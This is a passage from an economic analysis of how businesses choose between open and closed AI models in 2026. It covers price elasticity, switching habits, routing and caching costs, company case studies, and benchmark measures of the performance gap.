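Whether buyers actually choose this way is less clear. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) treats spending on each kind of work as a sign of how expensive a wrong answer is. In July, for example, back-office agents' share of spending was about two and a half times their share of tokens. But Vercel doesn't measure what errors cost, and OpenRouter's records only partly fit the idea. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025 users paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results), but $0.16 for legal questions, slightly less than for translation. A legal mistake can surely do more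 damage than a badly ranked web page. Finance and health fit better, as both cost more than the median category in *State of AI* (2025), a study by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter.

### How buyers respond to price

Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, found that cheaper models got only slightly more use on average than expensive ones, which suggests that buyers don't choose mainly on price. They compared each model's use with the average price its users paid after caching discounts, and a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at $1.96 per million tokens, had about twice the use of DeepSeek's V3-0324, at $0.39. Some models that cost around five cents had thousands of times less use than either. They conclude that proprietary suppliers keep their pricing power for critical work.

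Economists measure price sensitivity as an elasticity, the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% rise in price. The flat line corresponds to an elasticity of about −0.06. Taken at face value, this means price has little effect on how much buyers use a model.

It can't be taken at face value, because the line compares different products. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost five times as much as DeepSeek's model and had twice the use. If that pair measured how buyers respond to a price change, DeepSeek could have doubled its traffic by charging five times as much. The obvious explanation is that better models tend to cost more and also attract more users, so quality hides the effect of price. In simplified form:

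measured elasticity = response to price + (effect of quality on use × rise in quality with price)

A higher price reduces demand, but the higher quality that tends to come with it raises demand, so the two effects can nearly cancel even when buyers care a great deal about price. An elasticity of −0.06 would also be odd because a developer facing it could double its price, lose about 4% of its traffic and nearly double its revenue. Developers may hold prices down for a while to win customers, but it is hard to believe that all of them are passing up that much money.

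A better method is to hold the model fixed and vary only the price. Demirer and colleagues could do this for open models by comparing hosts of the same model. They ran three regressions on 32,539 daily observations from OpenRouter, and all three adjusted for speed, delay and the length of text a host accepts.

| What the estimate compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Different models, open and closed (Aubakirova and colleagues) | −0.05 to −0.07 |
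| Different open models and hosts on the same date (Demirer and colleagues) | −0.55 |
| Hosts of the same open model (Demirer and colleagues) | −1.08 |
| Hosts of the same open model on the same date, allowing for lasting differences between hosts (Demirer and colleagues) | −1.11 |

The estimate doubles from −0.55 to −1.11 when the comparison stays within one model. Demirer and colleagues prefer the second figure, which has a margin of error of about 0.4 either way, because they regard the comparison across models as biased. Some of the response to price may come from OpenRouter's software, which factors in price when customers let it pick the host.

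The −1.11 estimate measures how readily people switch between sellers of the same open model. That is much easier than switching from Claude to Kimi, so even this estimate doesn't settle how much Anthropic's customers care about price. Demirer and colleagues expect demand for models as a whole to respond considerably less to price, at least in the short run. Buyers of closed models may well be fairly insensitive to price, as Aubakirova and colleagues think, but the flat line doesn't show that they are.

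A direct estimate would require closed developers to change the price of an existing model, which they rarely do. In Demirer and colleagues' data, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weekly observations, weighted by use, compared with 10.5% for open models. Anthropic's 20% price cut with Fable 5.2 doesn't help much either, because the model changed too.

### Habit, brand and poor information

People who think buyers overpay accept these spending figures but argue that habit, brand and poor information could produce the same pattern as quality. A company that picks a familiar name and never tests another model looks the same in Vercel's records as one that tested ten models and chose the best.

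Some evidence suggests that buyers stay with closed models partly out of habit. Aubakirova and colleagues tracked how many users of each model came back in later months. About 40% of those who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 were still using it in the fifth month, a much higher rate than among people who started later. They think these early users had a problem that no previous model could solve, then built their systems around the one that could. They call the result "economic and cognitive inertia". Such buyers chose on quality at first, but they may stay after a better or cheaper model arrives, because switching would mean reworking their systems as well as changing a line of code.

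The Andreessen Horowitz survey also supports this view. OpenAI's customers often kept older models because they "work well enough", and Wang and colleagues say switching costs are rising. For AI products in general, 65% of the companies surveyed preferred established suppliers when they had the choice, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing. These benefits are real but have little to do with how well a model does the work.

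Many buyers also had little experience of the alternatives. Only about one in eight enterprise customers on Vercel's gateway ran an open model in production in June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). The others may have tested open models elsewhere, but they probably didn't choose closed models after using both kinds daily. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month up to mid-2025. Most of those with several models still put over 90% of their use through one. Demirer and colleagues do not determine whether open models get less use because of real differences in quality or because of buyers' doubts about them.

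Rapid turnover among models is weak evidence against habit, because it fits loyal customers about as well as people who shop around. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports Vercel data that give models a half-life of six weeks. Customers who change models that often are evidently attentive, but a customer who moves from one Claude model to the next adds to the turnover without considering another supplier. New Sonnet models took their use mainly from older ones.

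If poor information were the main cause, the premium should shrink as more buyers try open models. The evidence since July is mixed. In August, open models processed more than half of Vercel's tokens for the first time, but closed models still accounted for 86% of spending. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, calculates that a closed token cost 7.8 times as much as an open one. But some spending had begun to shift too, with open models' share rising from 8.6% in July to 14% in August.

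Two open models provide the best evidence that habit and brand don't explain why customers pay higher prices. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 both came out in June or July 2026, so nobody on Vercel's gateway could have been using them for long, and neither developer is as well known to Western businesses as OpenAI or Google. Customers still paid more than eleven times DeepSeek's average price per token for them, and the two developers accounted for over 90% of the growth in open models' share of spending in July. Vercel says they were the first open models to take on a meaningful share of the work that previously went only to closed developers. Buyers will evidently pay a lot more for a model that can do harder work, even from a supplier they barely know. This supports the case for expensive models, but it also means that Anthropic can keep charging a premium only if its models stay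 ahead of open ones.

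## The view that buyers should use both and choose by task

Most companies have both easy and hard work, so they can use both kinds of model. People who favour a mix would send new or complicated jobs to a frontier model and repeated, well-defined ones to a cheap open model, often one fine-tuned for the job. In *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026), Jerry Tang, whose company Atlas Cloud sells access to many models, says closed models are still best for demanding work like coding and video generation, while open ones often do very well at simple, specialised tasks.

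Chris Clark, co-founder of OpenRouter, suggests that companies can tell the two kinds of work apart by switching an agent to the newest and smartest model and checking whether its results improve (Goldman, 2026, *Why every company wants an AI model router right now*). If they don't, an older model could already do the task and the extra intelligence is wasted. In the same article, Tomás Hernando Kofman, head of Not Diamond, says most companies use the most powerful model for everything. Both men's companies sell routers, software that picks a model for each request, as the solution.

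### Two ways to route

The first kind of router chooses a model in advance. When a request arrives, a small, fast model labels it by type and difficulty. The router then looks up which models have done that type of work well enough in tests, and sends the request to the cheapest of them. The bill, as a fraction of what it would be with the expensive model alone, is:

new bill = 1 − *s* × (1 − *p*)

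Here *s* is the share of spending that moves to the cheap model, and *p* is the cheap model's price as a fraction of the expensive one's. If 70% of tasks move to a model at one seventh of the price, and all tasks are the same size, the new bill is 0.3 + 0.7/7, or 40% of the old one. The company saves 60%, minus the small cost of labelling each request.

Tasks are rarely the same size, though, and hard ones tend to use more tokens. If the easy 70% of tasks accounted for only 35% of spending, the saving would be 30%. The router will also send some easy tasks to the expensive model, which wastes a little money, and some hard tasks to the cheap one, which may produce bad work.

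The second kind is a cascade. The cheap model tries every task first, something checks the result, and only the failures go on to the expensive model:

expected cost = cheap attempt + check + (failure rate × expensive attempt)

Suppose the expensive model costs $1.00 a task, and the cheap one costs a seventh of that and fails 30% of the time. If a company tries the cheap model first and sends only the failures to the expensive one, it pays an average of about $0.44 a task, plus the cost of checking the cheap model's work. Sorting the tasks perfectly in advance would save four cents a task by avoiding the failed attempts, but the company would have to predict which tasks are hard. If checks are free, this cascade costs less than using the expensive model alone as long as the cheap model fails less than about 86% of the time.

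How well a cascade works depends on how reliably its check catches bad results. Automatic tests can catch much faulty code, but it is harder to tell whether a summary has left out something important. If the check misses one failure in ten in the example above, three in every hundred tasks end with an unnoticed bad result. Even if the expensive model never fails, the cascade is still cheaper overall as long as each unnoticed failure costs less than about $20.

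Agents can also divide a single job between models. In *Managing AI Coding Costs at Scale*, Wendell, Bhatia and colleagues describe two arrangements. With Anthropic's Advisor Tool, a cheap model does the work and calls on a stronger one when it gets stuck. With Devin Fusion, from the coding company Cognition, an expensive model runs the job and hands parts of it to a cheaper one.

### Why switching in the middle of a job is expensive

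A router that switches models during a long job loses the cached history that keeps an agent's costs down. Mark Austin, a vice president in AT&T's data office, said in Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy* that it may therefore be better to stay with a premium model even when a cheaper one could handle the next step.

Switching models partway through a task means processing the history again without a cache. Suppose, at December 2026 prices, an agent has 200,000 tokens of history with Claude Fable 5.2, and each further step adds 5,000 tokens of fresh input and 2,000 of output. Rereading the history from Fable's cache costs $0.04 a step. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nothing cached, so its first pass over the history costs $0.40. Kimi's lower prices for fresh input and output save $0.09 a step, and after the first pass cached text costs the same on both models. The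 switch breaks even after four steps, ignoring any charge for writing to the cache. If the agent later has to return to Fable after the cache has expired, processing the old history again costs $1.60.

LiteLLM, which makes the gateway software that AT&T's router runs on, says the problem is smaller than it looks. Its *August Townhall Updates* reports that routing combined with caching cost about half as much as caching alone. The company says this is because caches last at least five minutes, and a busy router usually returns to each model before then. That may hold for agents working without a break, but Uber found that its engineers often left sessions idle for longer than five minutes, so Uber now pays to keep their caches for an hour.

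### Databricks' test

Databricks, which sells data and AI software, tested a router it built for coding agents and launched in August 2026. In *Smart Routing in Unity AI Gateway*, Mathur, Zhou and colleagues explain that a small model labels each task from its description, noting for instance which part of the system has to change, whether the description includes an error message, and how localised the fix looks. The router starts from a mid-sized model and moves up or down based on the labels. The router uses only the description and some metadata, without the answer, the tests or anything about the codebase. It keeps the same model for the whole session to preserve the cache.

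On Databricks' internal coding benchmark, the router scored higher than any single model and cost 65% as much per task as Claude Opus 5. On public benchmarks it matched Opus 5 at 44% of the cost. A router can outscore every model it uses because different models fail on different tasks.

Using Opus 5 as the baseline probably overstates the router's savings. Wendell and colleagues, who also work at Databricks, report that Opus 5 compared poorly on cost with the older Opus 4.8, so a company that had stayed with 4.8 would presumably save less. They also rank moving to cheaper models above routing for saving money. A company that made a mid-sized model its default might get much of the benefit without a router. Databricks sells the product, and outsiders can't rerun the internal benchmark. The router chooses among both closed and open models, so the result supports choosing by task more than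 it supports open models.

Mathur and colleagues also acknowledge that benchmark tasks come with complete instructions, while real developers often start with a symptom or a rough idea. The router had to commit to a model based on that first message, and the choice could be wrong by the fourth request.

Less than three months after the launch, Databricks stopped routing the first message. Databricks' *Unity Gateway release notes* (2026) record that from 5 November the router handled only subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts for parts of a job. Databricks also paused the feature for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The main session now stays on its default model, according to Databricks' *Select models or use Smart Routing*. The company presents the change as an improvement, citing costs up to 70% lower in internal benchmarks and the slowest routing decisions taking about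 two seconds instead of nine. The change also moves away from the original idea of picking the right model for a developer's whole task. Subagents are easier to route because a machine writes their instructions in full and each one starts with no cache to lose.

### AT&T

AT&T, the American telecoms company, is the best-documented large user of both kinds of model. It processes about 45 billion tokens a day. Open models handled 20% of its AI use in May 2026 and 40% by early September, according to Tan. The company wants to reach 70% within a year, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by 이 (2026) in *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서*. AT&T told Tan that it doesn't use Chinese models. It relies on American ones such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, so a company can shift to open models without using the Chinese suppliers that dominate the market for them.

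The savings are harder to pin down because the published figures cover different things. Andy Markus, AT&T's chief data and AI officer, gave figures to Tan in Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* and in his own post, *The Tokenomics Equation* (2026). In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely quotes another figure that Austin gave to The Information.

| Reported saving | What it covers | Reported by |
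|---|---|---|
| As much as 90% | AI costs, without a stated baseline | Markus |
| 80% to 90% | Certain applications moved from closed to open models | Dow Jones |
| Up to 80% | AI costs compared with earlier in 2026 | Tan |
| Up to 56% | Some advanced tasks such as coding, with quality 2% lower | Gergely |
| Roughly none | Total cost, while daily tokens rose from 8 billion to 45 billion | Fierce Network |

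Austin says AT&T's total costs have stayed relatively flat since last year, so the often-repeated 80% is almost certainly not a cut in its whole bill. If all tokens had cost the same, moving 40% of them to open models would have saved at most 40%, even if the open models were free. With more than five times as many tokens, a flat bill means the average token costs about 82% less, which may be roughly what the larger figures describe. Some of that fall probably came from caching, cheaper closed models and a different mix of work. AT&T doesn't plan to stop buying closed models. The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills* reports that the company aims to keep employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI models flat in the coming years.

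AT&T's method is probably more useful to other companies than its percentages. Austin's team ranks about 150 AI applications by tokens and cost, then looks for those that have run on a closed model for more than a year. Open models should have caught up with those older closed models by now, perhaps with small changes to the prompt. These applications account for about a quarter of AT&T's tokens. The team also found seven applications, most of which sort items into fixed categories, that could run on traditional machine learning instead of a language model. AT&T now summarises customer service calls entirely with open models, while its programmers still use frontier models to generate complex code.

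### Tinder and Uber

Tinder shows why companies have become interested in cheaper models, but it hasn't yet shown that using a mix of models saves money. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, told the *Financial Times* that the dating app's AI spending rose from an annual rate of about $1 million in January 2026 to $10 million by July. The company has started moving some requests from non-technical users to open models. Kuruvila considers models like GPT Astra and Claude Fable good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). If open models reach that level, he sees little reason to pay more for those tasks.

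Uber has published better before-and-after figures, but people have often misread them. In *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, Medisetty (2026), an engineer at Uber, reports that the cost per 1,000 requests fell almost 34% from its peak and the cost per session fell 52%. Medisetty held the model constant when measuring both figures, so the reductions reflect changes such as longer caching, less reasoning by default and shorter histories, not a switch of models. Gergely nevertheless thinks Uber's move to open models was the largest source of savings.

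Uber's total bill didn't clearly fall either. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports that token costs declined, but Medisetty describes total spending as fairly stable since April, while weekly requests rose to 9.4 times their February level by August. That is still impressive, but a company could get much of the same result using only closed models.

Uber's automatic code reviewer is better evidence for choosing by task. Engineers built a benchmark from real code changes with known bugs and compared ten model configurations on accuracy and cost. In the chart that Gergely reproduces, a review cost at most $0.30 with an open model and from $0.50 to $2.50 with a frontier model. Medisetty says switching models made the reviewer more accurate and much cheaper. Uber also gives subagents a weaker model by default, which Medisetty calls the most effective of its default settings.

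### Why a fine-tuned small model can win

Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model's weights using examples of one kind of work, such as past customer requests paired with the replies that resolved them. A model that only answers refund requests needs little of a frontier model's knowledge of law, chemistry or poetry, so a small one may have enough capacity. It can also learn a company's product names, internal rules and common mistakes, which a closed developer's training data never included.

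Speed is another reason to choose a small model. Decagon, which sells customer service agents, runs about 90% of its workloads on open models. Its chief executive, Zhang (2026), explains in *Everyone is wrong about open source AI in the enterprise* that the company needs small models because customers won't wait eight seconds for each reply. Zhang says these models become good enough only after heavy fine-tuning, and closed developers don't let Decagon tune their models in the way it needs. Zhang treats the lower cost as a secondary benefit.

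AT&T made OTel 2.0 by further training Google's Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens of telecoms text. Powell reports in *AT&T’s OTel 2.0 is now live* that the model went to the top of the Open Telco leaderboard. Powell works for the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, which supplied some of the training data and so isn't a neutral judge. The ranking shows that a fairly small model can lead on specialised knowledge after this kind of training, but not that OTel would do better than a frontier model on AT&T's other work.

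In March 2026, Pinterest said its open models performed about as well as frontier models at less than 10% of the cost, particularly on tasks involving images, according to Fortune's *Why Pinterest is going all in on open source AI* (2026). In its second-quarter results call, the company claimed better performance than closed models for its own uses, at less than 8% of the cost per transaction (*Q2 2026 Transcript*, 2026). It credits further training on its own data, which no outside developer has. This is a company's account to its investors, and it compares the open models with comparable closed models. Gergely presents the figure as a drop from $100 to $8 in Pinterest's own spending, which the company didn't claim.

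Training a specialised model can take a lot of work. Microsoft's *First-of-its-kind telecom AI deployment* reports that one small model processed more than 700 billion tokens a month, about half of AT&T's ordinary monthly use, while helping to prepare OTel's data and train it. Most fine-tuning projects are far smaller, but their results may soon be outdated. Deshpande's *Open-Weight Models in the Enterprise* (2025) describes a "fine-tuning treadmill" in which a company spends six months and $500,000 tuning a model, then has to start again when a better base model comes out. The figures are illustrative, but AT&T did release OTel 2.0 just four months after the first version.

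Zhang, who has an incentive to promote fine-tuning, thinks most companies aren't ready for it. He says a company first needs a task that has stopped changing, enough examples, and enough traffic to justify the effort. While a task is still new, he recommends paying for a general frontier model.

### How much volume a router needs

Routing has fixed costs because someone must build tests from the company's own work and repeat them as models change. Mathur and colleagues counted 33 new models in 2026, or about one a week, by the time they launched their router in August. Many aren't worth adopting, but finding that out takes work. Wendell and colleagues report that Stripe, a payments company, tested Claude Opus 4.7, found that it cost more than 4.6 with no meaningful improvement, and didn't offer it to staff. Clark adds that a router's operator has to monitor thousands of connections to models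 for outages and changes, although a company can pay a gateway to do this.

The break-even point is simple to estimate:

smallest bill worth routing = cost of upkeep / saving rate

If testing and upkeep for a router take 80 hours of an engineer's time each month at $90 an hour, they cost $7,200 a month. Wendell and colleagues put the saving from routing at a little over 30%, and companies told Goldman it could reach 30%. At a 30% saving, a company needs a monthly AI bill of at least $24,000 to break even. Match Group, which owns Tinder, spends about $600 a month on tokens for the average software engineer, according to Global Dating Insights' *Match Group Implements AI Spending Budgets for Employees*. A company that spent the same amount per engineer would need 40 engineers to break even, and more to make a worthwhile saving.

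A large percentage saving can be a small amount of money. In Lo's *51% Cost Savings Reported From a Live Production Deployment*, LiteLLM reports that one customer saved 51% after giving LiteLLM's router to more than 450 users. That came to $12,249 over 270,000 requests, or about $27 per user, which would pay for 136 hours of engineering at about $90 an hour. The saving is also measured against sending every request to a flagship model, which a careful buyer wouldn't do.

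A cheap model can also raise the bill if it is the wrong one for the task. Kofman warns that smaller models may take longer to do the same work. Companies still find closed models better for some jobs. In Fierce Network's *T-Mobile says open AI models aren’t just about cost*, T-Mobile says proprietary models are still ahead for talking to customers in real time. Decagon uses mostly open models for customer service, but it has the data and staff to tune them, so both companies may be right about their own situations.

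Many businesses were still experimenting in August 2026. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), Scott Likens of the consultancy PwC said that clients constantly asked about open models but that he didn't yet see them used at scale. The work-management software company Smartsheet was considering open models for simple tasks but still favoured frontier ones. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that develops open models, said that they become an obvious option once a company has plenty of user traffic and data.

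Smaller companies can choose by task without a router. Match Group keeps its most expensive models off by default and asks employees to give a specific reason for using them. This approach is somewhat less convenient, and employees will sometimes choose badly, but it doesn't require a classifier or a weekly benchmark.

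## How far open models trail in performance

At the end of 2026, the best open model is well behind the best closed model on difficult work and closer to it on everyday questions. In late November, the best closed model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and the best open model scored 46. Researchers who measure the gap in time estimate that open models are about four months behind overall and six or seven months behind on some kinds of work. People who compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them notice less of a difference, and they have even preferred an open model for building web pages.

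### Index points

Artificial Analysis gives every model the same nine tests and takes a weighted average of the scores, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. Some tests have a right answer or an automatic check. For others, AI judges grade the work against a list of requirements or choose the better of two submissions.

The table shows the top closed and open scores at five points in 2026. The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the November scores from the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a Japanese-language comparison of open models.

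| Date in 2026 | Index version | Best closed model | Best open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 4 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6, 54 | 6 |
| 16 June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 44 | 16 |
| Mid-July | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 |
| 27 October | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
| Late November | 5.0.1 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 19 |

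Moonshot hadn't yet published the weights of K3 in mid-July or of K3.1 Pro in October. If only downloadable models count, the October gap was about 25 points.

The gap has changed partly because the tests have changed. When Artificial Analysis revised the index in June, GPT-5.5 fell from 60 to 55 and Kimi K2.6 from 54 to 43, so the gap between them doubled from 6 points to 12 although neither model had changed. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 when Artificial Analysis tested it on 1 September, but 53 on version 4.3, which came out soon afterwards. Scores are comparable only within a version. Within version 5, the gap grew from 12 to 19 in about a month because Anthropic released a stronger model and no open developer did.

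Open models' standing also depends heavily on one company. After Kimi K3.1 Pro, the next best open model in November was Tencent's Hy4 with 35, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 33 and GLM-5.3 with 32. Mistral Large 4 scored 26. Inkling 2 Small, made by the American company Thinking Machines, scored 31 and is an option for companies that avoid Chinese models, as AT&T does. Without Kimi, open models trail Fable 5.2 by at least 30 points.

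An index point doesn't represent a fixed amount of work. AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects, counts for 15% of the index, and Artificial Analysis converts its ratings into scores by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. If a model gains 100 rating points, enough to win about 64% of comparisons with a previously equal rival, its index score rises by 0.75. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests computer tasks done by typing commands, counts for 10%, so a model must solve five more of its 66 tasks to gain the same 0.75. A buyer might value one of these improvements far more than the other.

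### The gap in months

The best open models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. To measure the lag, Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day in the 2026 period, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time between those two dates.

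"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch randomly resamples its benchmark scores many times, recalculates the scale each time, and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6 on the scale, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November, scored 153.5. By the stricter rule, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

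Epoch also warns that the true gap in ability may be larger, because closed developers don't always release their most capable models. That matters little to buyers, who can't buy unreleased models.

Mozilla reached a similar figure from different data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found a lag of 4.4 months. Closed models' horizons doubled every 5.5 months, so the lag corresponds to a ratio in task length of:

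2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

Open models' horizons were growing faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla's September figures gave some reason to expect this, because the gap on Epoch's scale had narrowed from an average of eight points to five. The Artificial Analysis scores since October suggest the opposite.

When closed models improve quickly, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In June, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated from Artificial Analysis' scores in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, another closed model, already scored nine points higher than GLM-5.2.

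Older estimates put open models much further behind, but they used different methods. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 report in which Epoch estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch's later average of three months covers some of the same period, so the drop from 22 months to four is at least partly due to a change in measurement.

### Blind votes

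The website Arena, also known as LM Arena, turns users' blind votes into ratings like those in chess. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey, uses these ratings, adjusted for the style of the answers, to compare the top closed and open models.

A difference in ratings implies how often people would prefer the higher-rated model:

share preferring the higher-rated model = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

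| Date | Lead of the top closed model | Lead as reported by Stanford HAI | Implied share preferring the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 174 points | 15.2% | 73% |
| August 2024 | 7 points | 0.5% | 51% |
| March 2026 | 49 points | 3.3% or 3.4% | 57% |

Open models nearly caught up with closed ones in 2024, but fell behind again when OpenAI and Google released models that reason before answering. In March 2026, the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and the open model GLM-5 had 1,454. The report gives this 49-point lead as both 3.3% and 3.4%, apparently because it divides by the higher rating in one place and the lower rating in another.

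Neither percentage means much, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, the same lead would shrink to about 2% without any change in users' preferences. The preference share implied by the ratings is easier to interpret. In March, users would have preferred the open model's answer in about 43 of 100 comparisons with the best closed model.

Votes probably understate the gap on hard tasks. Both models can answer many of the questions people ask on a chat site, and voters can't easily spot subtle errors in unfamiliar subjects. Votes are a better guide for individuals who want a pleasant and useful chatbot than for a company that wants an agent to work unsupervised for hours.

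### What "90% of the performance" means

Supporters of open models often say that these models deliver about 90% of the performance of closed ones. Nagle and Yue's figure of 89.6% is a usage-weighted ratio of scores on GPQA, a test of science questions. Other scores give very different ratios. Kimi K3's index score was 95% of Claude Fable 5's in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's was 71% of Fable 5.2's in November.

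Even if the 90% figure is reliable, an open model can make many more errors than a closed one. If the closed model answers 90% of questions correctly and the open model answers 81%, the open model scores 90% as high but makes almost twice as many mistakes.

Long tasks magnify the difference. When every step must be right, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step therefore completes a 100-step task in 37% of attempts, while one that is right 97% of the time completes it in only 5%. The weaker model has 98% of the stronger model's accuracy per step, but the stronger model finishes nearly eight times as many tasks.

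The same reasoning applies to Mozilla's comparison. It puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, so an open model 1.74 times worse would have a horizon of about 7 hours. Mozilla says either kind of model can do tasks under eight hours. That is too generous to both, since a horizon is the length at which a model fails half the time. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour of work, the success rates would be roughly:

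| Time a person would need | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 63% | 45% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 30% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 9% |

Real agents don't fail at a constant rate, and they can notice and repair some of their mistakes. Good checks help the weaker model most. Suppose an automatic test catches every wrong step and the model gets one more try, with the same chance of success as before. Over 100 steps, a model that gets 99% of steps right on the first try would then finish 99% of tasks, and one that gets 97% right would finish 91%. A company with thorough tests may find an open model good enough for work at which it would otherwise almost always fail.

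### Strengths and weaknesses by task

The gap varies a lot by type of work. Mozilla collected most of the results below in its September edition and notes that vendors ran most of its coding comparisons. The AA-Briefcase ratings come from Artificial Analysis, the language scores from *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026), and the last row from *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, 2026).

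| Work | Open model | Closed model | Who ran the test or reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building web pages (Code Arena) | Kimi K3, first place | All behind K3 | Arena, from developers' votes |
| Computer tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Kimi K3, 88.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8 | Mozilla, mostly from vendors |
| Fixing real software (FrontierSWE) | Kimi K3, 81.2 | Claude Fable 5, 86.6 | Mozilla, mostly from vendors |
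| Office projects (AA-Briefcase) | Kimi K3, 1,543 | Claude Fable 5, 1,574 | Artificial Analysis |
| Professional work (GDPval-AA v2) | Kimi K3, 92 points behind | Claude Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis |
| Finding facts in a million tokens of text | DeepSeek V4-Pro, 41% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 89% | Mozilla |
| Dialogue games, average of 30 languages | GLM-5.2, 62.6 | GPT-5.4, 88.8 | Hakimov and colleagues |
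| Amazon's coding test | Amazon Ergo, 65% | Claude Opus 5.5, 85% | Amazon |

Open models have had their clearest success in front-end coding, the work of building the visible part of websites and apps. On Code Arena, developers compare two models' attempts at the same page and choose the better one without knowing which model made it. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, K3 started in first place with a preliminary rating of 1,679 and led in six of seven categories. The result is unlikely to be a benchmark artifact, because developers judged the pages blind and many businesses pay for this kind of work.

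Both models scored near the top of the scale on computer tasks, which makes their near tie less impressive. Artificial Analysis has since moved to a harder version of Terminal-Bench. K3 also won tests of writing programs, editing spreadsheets and researching the web, though it lost to Fable 5 on tickets from real software projects.

On GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work, Fable 5 leads K3 by 92 points, which implies that judges would prefer its work about 63% of the time. Its lead on AA-Briefcase, another such test, is 31 points, which implies about 54%. K3 met 51% of the graders' requirements on Briefcase, and Fable 5 met 56%. K3's analysis was about as good as Fable's, but its presentation was weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and K3 took nearly an hour per task. K3 might be good enough for a spreadsheet that a colleague will check and tidy, but it is less clearly suited to a report that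 goes straight to a client.

Results also differ between industries. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Fable 5 led all six of Artificial Analysis' industry rankings before K3 came out. In engineering, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 53, two points behind GPT-5.5. In strategy and operations, the best open model scored 38.

The open model's weaker retrieval is a serious problem for anyone who wants to search contracts or case files. In the test, a model must find several facts hidden in a very long text. But the comparison covers only one open model and one closed model, and DeepSeek has since retired V4-Pro, so the gap may be smaller now.

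The gap between open and closed models is best documented in smaller European languages. Hakimov and colleagues, at the University of Potsdam, had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages. In one game, for example, the player describes a word without using forbidden terms. A program scored whether the models followed the rules and how well they played. In all 24 official EU languages, both closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, beat all seven open ones. The weaker closed model's lead over the best open model ranged from 5.6 points in Greek to 35.8 in Irish. Every open model did worst in either Irish or Maltese.

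Open models also trailed by 16 points or more in English, so language doesn't fully explain the gap. The tests limited most replies to 500 tokens, which may have hurt models that reason at length, and each model played only once in each language. Kimi K3 wasn't tested. Even so, a business serving customers in Irish or Maltese would need strong evidence before choosing one of the open models tested.

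Ergo, a cheaper open model, failed 35% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, more than twice the 15% that Opus 5.5 failed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open model, scored higher than Ergo on two other coding tests, so this comparison doesn't show how far the best open models trail.

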